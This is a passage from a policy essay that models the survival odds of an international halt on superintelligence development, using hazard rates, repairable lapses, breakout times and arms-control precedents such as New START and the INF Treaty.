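The last row of the table combines the two forces. It uses the same falling path, but the 0.5% floor grows as it would if costs fell by a factor of 1.2 a year.

| Path, starting at 2.3% a year | 10 years | 30 years | 50 years | Half-life |
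|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 79% | 50% | 32% | 30 years |
| Rising, cost falls 3-fold a year | 16% | almost 0% | almost 0% | 7 years |
| Rising, cost falls 1.2-fold a year | 74% | 17% | 0.2% | 18 years |
| Falling towards 0.5% | 85% | 73% | 65% | 103 years |
| Falling politics, rising technology | 83% | 58% | 22% | 35 years |

In the combined case, the hazard falls to about 1.5% by year 12 and returns to 2.3% by about year 27. People watching the agreement in its second decade would see a good record and an improving trend just before the risk began to climb. Exponential growth eventually outweighs any fixed political improvement, so a very long halt depends on keeping the growth rate close to zero.

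These curves are illustrations, not forecasts. No data support the assumption that a tenfold fall in cost doubles the number of capable states. The ordering of the paths is more reliable than the percentages, and it suggests that the effectiveness of the research ban could matter more than anything in the historical record.

### Does a small yearly risk make failure inevitable?

One argument against a long halt is that any positive annual risk of failure must eventually produce a failure. This is correct if the hazard rate h is constant, because the probability of surviving t years, exp(−ht), approaches zero however small h is. But it matters in practice only under conditions that may not hold.

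An agreement is certain to fail eventually only if its total hazard, H(t), grows without limit, because its probability of surviving to time t is exp(−H(t)). Suppose the hazard starts at 3% a year and shrinks continuously at 5% a year. It is positive every year, but the total never exceeds 0.03/0.05 = 0.6, so 55% of such agreements would never fail.

A cumulative hazard with no upper limit can still grow very slowly. For example, if the annual hazard after t years is 3% / (1 + t/10), the cumulative hazard H(t) is 0.3 · ln(1 + t/10), and 25% of agreements would last a thousand years.

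The argument may well be right that an AI agreement's annual risk of failure would not shrink towards zero, because people would still know how to build the systems and computers would probably improve. If the risk falls but never drops below 0.5% a year, the agreement is certain to fail eventually.

However, a halt on that path also has a 65% chance of lasting fifty years. A halt only needs to last until it has served its purpose, so an agreement that is certain to fail eventually can still be likely to last long enough. The inevitability argument is much stronger on the steep rising path, where half of all halts would fail within about seven years.

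Expecting the agreement to fail could also make it fail. Scher and colleagues expect that leaders may one day have to weigh the danger of a rival's secret project against the danger of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. A leader who was sure the halt would fail would have a strong reason to leave first. If several governments reasoned this way, that belief alone would raise the failure rate.

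### Lapses that governments can repair

The argument also assumes that the first failure is final, but many past failures were not. SALT I expired in 1977, and both sides kept observing it. The notes to the draft treaty from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* give the example of the World Trade Organization, which kept the rules of GATT, the 1947 trade agreement it replaced. A count of endings also leaves out near misses such as New START, which was within days of expiring when its extension took effect on 3 February 2021 (Congressional Research Service).

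If only a fraction r of lapses is irreversible, the rate of irreversible failure is not h but hr. Uncertainty about h carries over, so the survival formula becomes

S(t) = ((b + T) / (b + T + rt))^(a + d)

At the central estimate, the chance of avoiding an irreversible lapse for thirty years is 51% if every lapse is irreversible, 71% if half are (r = 50%), and 84% if a quarter are (r = 25%). These figures assume that governments restore the agreement quickly and that one lapse does not make the next more likely.

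For an AI halt, r depends largely on a race between repair and development. A lapse becomes irreversible if someone builds superintelligence before governments restore the limits. Let the breakout time B be the number of years a state would need after a lapse, and let repair take m years on average, with a constant chance of success at any moment. Then

r = exp(−B/m)

Scher and colleagues accept that their plan could leave a short breakout time, because it lets existing AI chips stay in use under monitoring. They think a country might need a decade or more to rebuild if states decommissioned the chips and the factories that make them. The table compares breakout times of one and ten years.

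| Average time to repair | Breakout time | Irreversible share of lapses | No irreversible lapse in 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1 year | 61% | 67% |
| 2 years | 10 years | 0.7% | over 99% |
| 10 years | 1 year | 90% | 55% |
| 10 years | 10 years | 37% | 78% |

A long breakout time helps most when an agreement can be repaired quickly, and the record on quick repair is mixed. Budlong noted in November 2021 that the Iran nuclear deal was still being renegotiated more than three years after the American exit. She also reported that Washington and Moscow were expected to have to negotiate a new treaty when New START ran out, but it expired in February 2026 without a successor. After the United States left the INF Treaty in 2019, Russia waited until 2025 to announce that it would no longer abide by the limits, and the two countries did not repair the agreement in those six years.

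Secret projects are harder still, because nobody can repair a violation before finding it. If finding it takes about nine years, as in the Soviet biological weapons and INF Treaty cases, the rows with a ten-year repair time apply, and even ten years may be too short.

The value of r should therefore differ by type of failure. On the widest definition, the twelve failures among the sixteen agreements were three hidden violations, four withdrawals, and five expiries or replacements. Suppose, as a guess, that 60% of hidden violations, 40% of withdrawals, and 10% of expiries or replacements would be irreversible in an AI halt. The expected number of irreversible failures is then 1.8 + 1.6 + 0.5 = 3.9 out of 12, so r is about one-third. The annual rate is 3.3% for all failures and 1.1% for irreversible ones, so the chance of thirty years without a failure is 38% if all failures count and 73% if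 only irreversible ones do.
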